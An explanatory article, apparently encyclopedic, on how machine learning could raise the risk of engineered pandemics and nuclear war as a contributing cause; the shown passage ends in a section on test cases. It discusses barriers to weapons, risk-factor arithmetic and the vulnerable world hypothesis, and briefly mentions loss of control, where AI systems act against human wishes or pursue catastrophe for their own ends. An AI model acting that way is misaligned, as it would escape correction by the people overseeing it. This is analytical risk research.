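# Machine learning as a contributing cause of biological and nuclear catastrophe

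## Existential risk, dual-use technology and the two weapons

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly every AI system in the news works this way. One danger researchers see is that AI could increase the likelihood or severity of a catastrophe involving nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, which are disease-causing organisms that people have deliberately altered. AI could do this even if it were only a tool that people used and had no aims of its own.

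### Existential and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an irrecoverable loss of humanity's long-term potential. The idea comes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bostrom (2013) includes both the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and any permanent, drastic ruin of its prospects, while Ord (2020) refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since an extinct species has no potential left.

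A global catastrophe does severe damage worldwide but leaves humanity able to recover. An all-out nuclear war that killed most people alive could be either a global or an existential catastrophe, depending on what happened afterwards. The number of dead could be the same in both cases. In an example from Greaves, the survivors fall back to bare subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns. That war would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would survive but lose almost everything it might have become. If the survivors instead rebuilt over some centuries, the war would be a global catastrophe, though still by far the worst event in recorded history.

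Greaves illustrates an awkward consequence of this with the example of a world dictatorship that looks permanent. People living shortly after the takeover could not know whether it would last, so they could not know whether an existential catastrophe had taken place. The same would be true of survivors of a nuclear war.

"No recovery" should also allow for a small chance of recovery. Suppose the dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling. The best future that was possible before is still possible, so if "potential" meant the best possible future, humanity would have lost none of it. Greaves thinks this is the wrong result and prefers to measure potential by expected value, which weights the worth of each possible future by its probability. In the case of the war, if a recovered civilisation is worth V and a permanently ruined one close to nothing, a 1% chance of recovery leaves the best case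 at V but the expected value at about 0.01V. By that measure, the war is an existential catastrophe even though civilisation could recover.

Governments do not always use the terms this way. When Congress added definitions to Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code in December 2022, it limited "existential risk" to human extinction and used "global catastrophic risk" for anything else that would seriously set back civilisation worldwide. A permanent collapse after a nuclear war is therefore a global catastrophic risk under the statute, although Bostrom and Ord would class it as existential. The statute's examples of such threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war and dangers from emerging technologies.

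Whether either weapon could end humanity is disputed. An existential risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe but need not cause one itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives war between great powers as the usual example.

### Dual use

Dual-use knowledge or tools are those that people can turn to beneficial or harmful ends. Even a kitchen knife is dual-use in a weak sense, but the term is mainly useful where the harmful use could kill very large numbers of people and the beneficial use is too valuable to give up. An outright ban is then hard to defend, and most of the argument is about who should have access and on what terms.

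Biology and nuclear technology are the standard cases of dual-use technology because much of the peaceful work is the same as the weapons work. Vaccine research into how a pathogen infects people produces knowledge that someone else could use to make a disease worse. A country that produces its own fuel for power reactors gains facilities and expertise that bring it closer to a bomb.

The overlap between civilian and weapons uses takes a different form in each field. In nuclear technology it lies mostly in scarce material and large installations, which inspectors can visit and measure. In biology more of it lies in knowledge and ordinary laboratory equipment, and the dangerous product can multiply by itself. All else being equal, AI that mainly supplies information and advice can therefore contribute more directly to biological weapons than to nuclear ones.

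AI is itself dual use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the example of a system that helps a researcher analyse a biological dataset. The same help could lower the barriers to harmful experiments.

### What has limited biological weapons

Attempts to build biological weapons have often failed. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) describes several of these failures. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo did not produce a working biological weapon, even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. Sandbrink attributes this partly to gaps in the scientist's understanding and partly to laboratory work that failed even though the cult had written protocols for it. Much of what a competent laboratory worker knows is tacit knowledge, skill that comes from practice and is hard to pass on in writing.

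More money and people do not remove the problem. Sandbrink reports that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back both the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, even though they had state backing. Materials are a further obstacle, since most individuals have no access to dangerous biological agents and the leading firms that make DNA to order voluntarily screen orders.

A weapon that spreads from person to person can infect the attacker's own side. The United States developed biological weapons during the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, according to Sandbrink, because they did not keep for long and might have harmed friendly troops. Iraq never used its own, probably because its leaders doubted that the weapons would work and feared retaliation. These concerns matter to a government with an army and a population to protect, but would matter little to a group that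 did not care who died. The difficulty of controlling these weapons has therefore probably restrained states more than it could ever restrain an apocalyptic cult. The world has relied mainly on the shortage of skill and materials for protection against such groups.

### What has limited nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are known to work, but the difficulty of producing fissile material, whose atoms split in a chain reaction to release the bomb's energy, has kept them in few hands. Production takes industrial plant on a scale that few governments and no terrorist group have managed. This constraint is tight enough that *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), bases its estimates of nuclear arsenals partly on how much fissile material each state has probably produced.

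All nine nuclear arsenals that Kristensen and Korda count belong to states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. They estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States own almost 86% of the world's warheads. China has far fewer, about 620, up from around 600 a year earlier.

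The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. SIPRI estimates that the stockpiles available for use grew by roughly 130 warheads during 2025, and Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon outpace dismantlement. The numbers are also getting harder to check because New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, ending the official declarations it required.

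With so many weapons ready for use, the main restraint has been deterrence, the expectation that a nuclear attack would bring nuclear retaliation and ruin whoever started the war. Deterrence gives governments a reason not to use nuclear weapons, but also a reason to want them. The German broadcaster DW reported SIPRI's finding that more governments are again relying on nuclear weapons for national defence. It also cited a SIPRI researcher who pointed to Finland and Sweden, long-standing supporters of nuclear disarmament whose policies have changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Deterrence also depends on leaders reading a crisis correctly, perhaps in very little time.

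AI would contribute to biological and nuclear catastrophe at different points. Someone has to make an engineered pathogen before using it in an attack, and AI could help with that work. Thousands of nuclear warheads already exist, so AI has less to add to their destructive force, and the concern is more about how it might affect decisions to use or acquire nuclear weapons.

### Language models and biological design tools

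Most of the debate about AI and biology concerns two kinds of system. Language models, such as ChatGPT, are trained on text and can answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and predict or propose molecules or genetic sequences. Their users are mostly scientists, and Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index*, describes how they could speed up the search for drugs and vaccines by supplying insights that once took years of experiments. This ability to speed up research also makes them dual use. RAND tracks them in its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* out of concern that malicious actors could misuse them.

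Sandbrink distinguished language models from biological design tools because they could increase risk in different ways. A language model can explain existing knowledge to people who lack it, which might let more people do harm. A design tool is little use to a beginner, but it might let an expert make something worse than was possible before. If both effects are real, they compound, because a language model could help less expert people use a design tool. In 2023 Sandbrink called these risks still largely speculative.

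The boundary between language models and biological design tools has since blurred, because developers now build AI agents, systems that take many steps towards a goal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents as language models with planning, memory and external tools added, and those tools can include biological software. The brief also warns against treating all biological AI as equally risky, since many tools only classify data or check its quality, and some serve defence. Design tools play no part on the nuclear side, where the systems at issue are language models and machine-learning programs that do a single job, such as sorting images.

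In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists described leading general AI systems that could search and summarise large bodies of text, write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help a user plan a research project of many steps. The February press release for the 2026 International AI Safety Report (PR Newswire, 2026) highlighted rapid improvement in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, and all three have improved further since then. At the end of 2026, the strongest systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work in large teams of agents, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. Their performance is still uneven. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a model may solve a hard coding problem and then fail on a similar one, and that a high mark in a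 law school admission test does not show that a model can practise law. Test scores are therefore weak evidence of what a system will achieve in a laboratory or a command post.

### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

Many people first encountered the idea that AI might threaten human survival in a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won computing's Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology also signed, but the leaders of Meta did not. According to the preamble to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the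 statement was meant to open up discussion of severe risks that people found hard to voice, and to make it common knowledge how many experts took them seriously.

The sentence lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a separate danger of comparable scale, and commentators have generally read it that way. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes it in a discussion of loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct them.

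In the argument about pathogens and nuclear weapons, by contrast, AI does its damage through the other two items on the list. If a human attacker started an outbreak with a language model's help, for example, it would be both a pandemic and an AI disaster. The people behind the statement had this possibility in mind too. Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* reports an email in which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, listed several ways AI could lead to large-scale harm, including its use to create biological weapons deadlier than natural pandemics.

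## The argument that machine learning makes existing dangers worse

The argument has four premises. No single author puts it in exactly this form, but most published versions contain something close to these steps.

1. Some existing technologies could cause an existential catastrophe or set one in motion.
2. Barriers now hold those technologies back. They include the skill and materials that a weapon takes, most people's lack of any wish to use one, deterrence, and the time that leaders have to deliberate.
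3. Machine learning lowers some of these barriers, or soon will.
4. Defences will not fully offset the change.

If all four are true, machine learning raises existential risk, even if no AI system has harmful aims.

The first two premises are about the world without AI, so most of the dispute concerns the third and fourth. Of the barriers, a shortage of skill and materials mostly stops small groups, while deterrence and time to deliberate restrain governments that already have the weapons.

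### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The idea is older than today's language models. AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, quotes a 2016 warning from Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought AI might speed up the development of enormously powerful technologies, which could do almost limitless damage in the wrong hands.

The most developed theory behind the argument comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about technology in general that covers AI only briefly. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the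 world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

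Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability correspond to biological and nuclear weapons. In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from everyday objects. Many cities would have been destroyed, because some of the millions of people able to build a bomb would have wanted to use it. The threat of punishment would not have been enough to prevent this, because some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", do not care about being caught.

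The more damage a single successful attack can do, the harder the weapon needs to be to make. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear device in a year. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years. A modest reduction in the skill required could therefore matter much more for pathogens than for bombs.

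A Type-2a vulnerability gives powerful actors a reason to use destructive power they already have. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither could expect to gain by attacking first. If some technology had made missile submarines easy to track, each side might have feared being destroyed if it did not strike first. This would have strengthened the incentive to fire the weapons without making them easier to build or fire. In a note, Bostrom lists AI among several advances that now threaten to undermine nuclear deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals.

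### Versions that put AI at the centre

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. They were thinking mostly of the systems behind social media, surveillance and cyber operations, so most of the routes to catastrophe they describe are political. Rivalry over AI could become an arms race between nuclear states and make a first strike more likely. It could also push governments towards biological weapons. Social media algorithms could spread false claims during a pandemic, so that fewer people accepted vaccination or quarantine. This last route bears on premise 4 because it weakens the defence without helping an attacker. They also raise the possibility that AI could help someone design a pathogen, but call it "admittedly speculative".

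Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these routes as a diagram, with arrows leading from AI to six known sources of existential risk. Tension between states affects five of the six. The diagram contains no numbers, and they warn against reading much into the number of arrows. Their paper gives good reason to think that such routes exist, but it is little help in judging how much any of them matters.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, make the biological case more directly. They treat bioterrorism as malicious use, separately from "rogue AIs" that escape human control. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and assume that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people. AI assistants could therefore increase both the number and the risk by orders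 of magnitude. AI might also help attackers make diseases deadlier or more transmissible. They think attackers have the advantage because a disease can spread across the world before a defence is ready. They give the example of the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected about one in four Americans and one in two Europeans within 100 days of its detection.

The assumption of proportionality is rough. Today's 30,000 experts have spent years working among colleagues who might have noticed something wrong. People who gained the ability from AI would not have been screened in this way, so they might be more likely to attack, though they would probably also be worse at it.

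Bostrom's reasoning suggests that orders of magnitude more people able to cause a catastrophe need not mean orders of magnitude more risk. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be, so the number of willing users it would take to devastate civilisation might be one or many thousands. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the possibilities cover five orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing users is a change of only about 0.3 orders of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which lowers the probability of devastation by 0.3/5, or about 6 percentage points. Bostrom's rough figure is a 5% or 10% reduction in risk. If AI instead made ten times as many willing people able to act, the probability would rise by about 20 points, and another tenfold increase would add 20 more, which is still alarming.

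On nuclear risk, Hendrycks and colleagues worry that competition will push militaries to automate until accidents can escalate before anyone can intervene. They describe a Soviet submarine in the Cuban Missile Crisis whose captain and political officer had both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and had enough time to persuade the captain to wait for orders from Moscow.

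AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 wiki page, sets the argument out formally. Its premises are that some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them, and that AI will markedly speed up their development and widen access to them. It concludes that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"). The argument covers future technologies as well as existing ones, but it lacks a premise about defences. Without something like premise 4, the conclusion does not follow, because protection might improve as fast as the danger grows. AI Impacts raises that possibility as a counterargument: if AI supplies more mental labour of every kind, it should also speed up the work of reducing risks. A second version, modelled on Bostrom's hypothesis, accounts for defences by supposing that some technology could give small groups extreme destructive power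 without giving other people the means to protect themselves.

AI Impacts also describes a version of the argument that concerns unpopular projects. Large projects have always needed many people's labour, which hinders any project that most people would refuse to join and many would try to stop. If AI can do most of the work, a plan for mass killing no longer needs many willing participants. This fits Sandbrink's finding that coordinating large teams in secret was a serious obstacle for the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes. AI Impacts itself objects that the argument doesn't establish how strong this effect is.

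The Federation of American Scientists was more cautious in *Converging Risks* (May 2026), which describes AI as a multiplier of existing capabilities. So far, AI lowers barriers and speeds up familiar kinds of attack without creating entirely new categories of harm. In biology, it can help supply missing information, but laboratory work, tacit knowledge and materials remain significant obstacles. The Federation thinks AI is unlikely to let non-state groups build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term, and is more concerned that it will leave governments less time to decide in a crisis. The report draws on workshops and other discussions with more than 300 people, so it is good evidence of what specialists think, but it does not measure AI's effect on these risks.

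### What the argument needs

None of these versions depends on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at mental work, or on AI systems whose goals conflict with their makers' wishes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately left out any AI with human-level general intelligence. Not every version involves an attacker, either. One of AI Impacts' versions covers only accidents, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

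The argument holds only if AI lowers a barrier that is holding someone back. If AI supplies only knowledge, a group that also lacks materials still cannot succeed, while a group that already has the materials may need nothing else. The overall effect depends on how many groups are in each position, which is hard for anyone outside an intelligence agency to know.

The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and threat as intent × capability. Because the terms multiply, extra capability adds no risk where there is no intent, and adds the most where the other terms are already high. The Federation warns against taking the formula literally, since the terms affect one another. For example, a group might begin to want a weapon only once it looked attainable.

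An estimate of how much AI worsens an existing danger should count only the change that AI itself makes. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues report that the cost of gene synthesis has been halving about every 15 months, which would make biotechnology more accessible even without AI assistants.

The argument also depends on AI helping attackers more than defenders. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explicitly decline to assess AI's net effect, so their paper alone cannot establish the conclusion. Timing also matters because, as Bostrom points out, the world is exposed if a destructive technology arrives before the protection against it, and for some weapons adequate protection may never arrive.

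### Three views of AI

How plausible premise 3 seems depends partly on what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists describes three views, which it calls "mirage", "normal technology" and "autonomous power".

People who see AI as a mirage think current systems are overhyped and their limits will last. They would mostly reject premise 3 for biology, because a system that only sounds expert will not make anyone a competent biologist. This view has become harder to defend as AI has advanced in mathematics and programming, although progress in those fields does not show that it can teach laboratory skills. The nuclear case is different because an armed force can adopt a system that does not work well. The Federation lists pressure to deploy systems before they are ready as a danger under the mirage view. A poor warning system could mislead officers or rush them, so even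 a firm sceptic about AI's abilities could accept premise 3 for nuclear weapons.

Those who see AI as a normal technology compare it with steam power or electricity. They expect it to have large effects, but over decades, as institutions reorganise around it. They still see human beings as the main source of threat and recognise the risk that dangerous capabilities will spread to less skilled people, which amounts to accepting premise 3. Large organisations such as health ministries may take years to change how they work, while a group of three people can use a chatbot without reorganising. A slow transition therefore may not give defenders the extra time to prepare that would weaken premise 4.

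On the autonomous power view, AI may soon far exceed human abilities and become an actor itself. Supporters of this view accept premise 3 most readily and expect the biggest changes within years. But they tend to worry less about misuse than about loss of control, and an AI system that pursued a catastrophe for its own ends would be an independent cause. The argument about existing dangers probably matters most to supporters of the normal technology view, because it gives them a reason to worry about existential risk without expecting AI to become an actor.

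### From global to existential catastrophe

Much of this literature supports a weaker claim, that AI makes some enormous disaster more likely, though not necessarily an existential one. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom chose this threshold because a disaster of that size could already justify drastic preventive measures, and he defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish the two less carefully. They introduce engineered pandemics as a possible "existential threat to humanity" and end the same discussion with a warning of "global catastrophe".

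Does the conclusion still follow if AI raises only the chance of a global catastrophe? Suppose that any existential catastrophe from these weapons would begin as a global one. Then:

P(existential) = P(global) × P(no recovery, given global)

If AI raised the chance of a global catastrophe this century from 10% to 12%, and the chance of never recovering from one stayed at 1%, existential risk would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. These figures are invented, but any increase in the chance of catastrophe would raise existential risk, perhaps only by a tiny amount, as long as the chance of never recovering is above zero and AI doesn't change it.

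AI might lower the average chance of no recovery, because the additional catastrophes could be milder. Suppose AI helped only amateurs, whose outbreaks were never severe enough to threaten recovery. The chance of a global catastrophe would still rise to 12%, but the average chance of no recovery would fall to about 0.83%, so existential risk would stay at 0.10%. Premise 1 therefore has to be true of the particular catastrophes that AI makes more likely, not just of pathogens or nuclear weapons in general.

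AI could also raise existential risk indirectly, even if neither biological nor nuclear weapons could end humanity by themselves. A pandemic or a limited nuclear war could leave governments too weak to deal with a later catastrophe that could. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Ord's definition of a risk factor, which includes anything that reduces humanity's ability to respond to an existential catastrophe.

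### Electricity and the internet

Another objection is that the argument applies to too many technologies. AI Impacts notes that many technologies speed up progress and that AI is not clearly worse than the others. Electricity runs every weapons laboratory, and the internet put scientific papers within almost everyone's reach. If they count as catalysts too, it is unclear what anyone learns from calling AI a catalyst. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are open to this objection because they class AI as a general-purpose technology, along with electricity and the combustion engine.

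Electricity and the internet probably did contribute to the danger, so the complaint about the label is fair. But technologies differ in how much they contribute and which barriers they affect. Electricity did little to change which groups could make a biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had ample electricity but failed to make a working one. The internet did more because it gave people information they would once have needed a specialist library to find, but they still had to understand it and do all the work themselves. AI could supply some of that understanding and labour. If it also replaced members of a team, it would remove the need to find many willing people and keep them quiet, a protection that earlier general technologies left largely in place.

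The size of this difference is a factual question, and it may be smaller than it sounds. Uplift trials can test part of it by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. If the two groups did equally well at realistic tasks, the complaint would be right about language models and untrained attackers, but it could still be wrong about experts or nuclear crises.

The comparison with electricity is also a reason to be more specific about which AI systems are dangerous. Bostrom recommends slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Nobody could sensibly have applied this principle to electricity as a whole, and AI is nearly as broad. It is easier to apply to particular systems. For example, there is a good case for delaying machine learning models that help design pathogens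 while speeding up those that detect outbreaks.

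## Contributing causes and independent causes

A contributing cause makes a catastrophe more likely or worse but needs other causes too, such as a human attacker or an existing arsenal. AI would be an independent cause only if an AI system itself pursued the catastrophe and used a weapon to cause it. In most arguments about pathogens and nuclear weapons, AI is a contributing cause. Its part can still be important. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a definition under which a source can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". But contributing causes are harder to measure, because several things have to go wrong together and it isn't obvious how much of the result to attribute to each.

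### Existential risk factors

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) offers a way to measure them. Ord had worked on global health, where researchers sort ill health by disease but also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Smokers die of lung cancer or heart disease, so smoking does not appear on a list of fatal diseases, although it is behind many of the deaths. Ord asks the same kind of question about existential risk. The size of a risk factor is the amount by which total existential risk would fall if the factor dropped from its present level to its minimum:

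Size of factor = P(existential catastrophe, given the factor at its present level) − P(existential catastrophe, given the factor at its minimum)

Both probabilities cover the same period, usually the next century.

The standard example of a contributing cause is war between great powers. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord guessed that ruling out such a war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. He put the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. He reasoned that countries with no prospect of war would cooperate more on other dangers and build fewer weapons. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a guess of 0.05% to 2% for the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war. Ord's figure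 is broader because it also includes other kinds of catastrophe that war, or preparation for it, would make more likely.

These numbers are very rough. *A critique of The Precipice*, written for a "red team" exercise, accepts the idea of risk factors but objects to Ord's reliance on intuition and expert opinion. It says there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and Ord's cover a century. That is a good reason to distrust the 1.7 points but not to drop the definition, since a quantity can be well defined even if nobody can estimate it well.

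The definition is harder to apply to AI than to war. A century without great-power war is easy to define, but the minimum level of AI could mean a world with no machine learning at all, or a world like the present one in which language models gave no help with dangerous biology. The two baselines would give very different answers. A world without machine learning would also lose whatever AI does to speed up vaccines or detect outbreaks, so the formula would measure AI's net effect. If the benefits were larger than the harms, the result would be negative, and AI would be what Ord calls a security factor, something that lowers existential risk. The result would also include catastrophes that an AI system caused in pursuit of its own goals, which are a separate concern. The formula would therefore be a better measure of how much AI adds to bioterrorism if it were applied to something narrower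 than AI, such as one kind of help from one kind of system.

Ord also warned that the concept of a risk factor could do harm, because almost everything that matters to society has some effect on existential risk and people might use this to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Calling AI a risk factor is therefore not very informative without a rough estimate of how much it raises the risk.

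### Origin, scaling and endgame

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages. In the first, origin, a catastrophe starts. It then grows until it affects the whole world (scaling), and finally kills everyone, including people in remote places (endgame). Extinction requires all three, so their probabilities multiply:

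P(extinction) = P(origin) × P(scaling, given origin) × P(endgame, given scaling)

For an engineered pathogen, origin would be the release and scaling the worldwide spread. For nuclear weapons, origin would be the first use and scaling the escalation to all-out war. In both cases, the endgame depends on what happens to the survivors. The formula describes extinction, but it also applies to existential catastrophe in general if the endgame includes a collapse from which the survivors never recover.

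AI could matter a great deal without being enough by itself to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities without AI are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, and that AI could double one or both of the first two.

| Effect of AI | Origin | Scaling | Endgame | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Doubles origin only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 in 10,000 |
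| Doubles scaling only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Doubles both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 4 in 10,000 |

If AI doubles both the chance that someone releases the pathogen and the chance that the world fails to contain it, the chance of a disaster that reaches the whole world rises from 1% to 4%. Because 99 out of 100 such disasters still stop short of extinction, the risk of extinction rises from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, and three quarters of that risk depends on AI. But AI alone is not sufficient for any of it, since extinction still requires someone to release the pathogen, the world to fail to contain it, and the survivors to die out.

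The table also shows why the contributions of risk factors can't simply be added together. If the risk starts at 4 in 10,000, removing AI's effect on origin would lower it by 2 in 10,000, and so would removing its effect on scaling. Removing both would lower it by only 3 in 10,000, because part of the risk exists only when both effects are present, and removing either one eliminates that part. Ord makes the same point about risk factors in general, which overlap and need not sum to one. So "three quarters of the risk depends on AI" and "three quarters of the risk depends on cheap gene synthesis" could both be true of the same pandemic.

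In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord was sceptical of arguments that rely on two disasters coinciding. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000, so it is hard for such a combination to make up a large part of total risk. This objection applies to scenarios in which an AI-assisted pandemic coincides with an unrelated nuclear war. It applies less where the same technology affects several stages of a disaster. If AI helps someone to start an outbreak and also fills social media with false claims about the vaccine, the two effects are not independent. Ord allowed that correlations would change the calculation, and said that he would welcome the scariest cases other people could construct.

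The multiplication is only as reliable as the evidence for each stage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step from an initial failure to an existential outcome needs its own support. A trial in which a language model helped beginners with biology would provide evidence about origin, but almost none about whether hospitals could cope or isolated populations would survive. They also warn against multiplying the same list of factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every kind of AI risk. High autonomy is central to some scenarios, but a person could do severe harm with a system that had hardly any.

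### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The Federation of American Scientists uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which separates risk into components rather than a sequence of events. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat succeed, and consequence means the resulting harm, including the effects of people's responses.

The formula is mostly useful for deciding where to intervene. Polio vaccination sharply reduced people's vulnerability without eliminating the virus. Hotlines between nuclear powers made governments less vulnerable to misunderstanding each other, while New START limited the number of weapons to reduce the consequences of a nuclear war. AI could affect any part of the formula. It might make an attacker more capable, add an unreliable program to a warning system, or leave less time to stop a conflict from spreading.

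Multiplying the terms gives only an approximate result because they affect one another. An attacker who finds one route blocked may look for another, so halving one weakness may not halve the risk.

The formula works poorly for accidents. It defines threat as intent × capability, so if no government intends to start a nuclear war, it wrongly puts both the threat and the risk at zero, however poor the warning systems are. One could repair the formula by counting each government's standing intention to retaliate if attacked, but that intention is also part of deterrence, which is one of the main protections against war. It seems better to use the formula only for attacks and to treat accidents separately.

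With highly autonomous AI, a vulnerability can also create a threat. The Federation points out that a weakness in the oversight of a powerful system could lead to loss of control, making the system itself a threat. The system would then have changed from a possible contributing cause to an independent one.

### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a classification by AI governance scholars Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who added structural risk to the more familiar categories of misuse and accident. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm. An accident happens when a fault or oversight makes a system behave in an unexpected and harmful way. Structural risk arises when AI changes the wider environment for the worse, as when two countries cut corners on safety because each fears falling behind.

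These categories call for different precautions. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, misuse may begin with a system that works as intended, so a developer who tested only for malfunctions would miss it. Structural risk may arise without a malfunction or a malicious user.

The classification doesn't separate contributing from independent causes, however. Both a faulty warning system and an AI system that developed harmful aims of its own would probably count as accidents, because their makers intended neither result. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main pathways to extinction in the literature, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems that adopt goals contrary to human interests. This division is closer to the distinction between contributing and independent causes, but it has no obvious place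 for structural risk.

### Decisive and accumulative paths

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes existential risks from AI by how the damage builds up over time. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an irreversible decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society's resilience over a long period, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of nuclear arsenals, in which each addition slightly raises international tension.

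AI can be a contributing cause on either the decisive or the accumulative path, although Kasirzadeh's examples of the decisive path involve superintelligent systems with dangerous goals, which would be independent causes. If a language model helped someone make a pathogen that killed most of the world's population within a year, AI would be a contributing cause of a decisive catastrophe. On the accumulative path, AI might spread false information and worsen relations between governments for a decade before any outbreak began. A pandemic that the world could once have contained might then end in collapse. In terms of the three stages, AI would have made scaling and the endgame more likely before the origin occurred.

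The accumulative hypothesis is a plausible account of how societies weaken, but it is much less clear that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh leaves where the critical thresholds lie to other work, so the hypothesis does not indicate how close the world is to one. Institutions that have declined also sometimes recover. Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who argues for extinction to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. Similarly, anyone who argues for gradual collapse needs to explain why nobody could rebuild.

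### Four test cases

For a particular catastrophe, it helps to ask whether it would have happened without AI, who intended it, and what else was needed to cause it.

Suppose someone who wants to start a pandemic succeeds after a language model supplies knowledge they lacked. The attacker chose the aim, so AI was at most a contributing cause. The pandemic also required materials, successful laboratory work and a failure to contain the outbreak.

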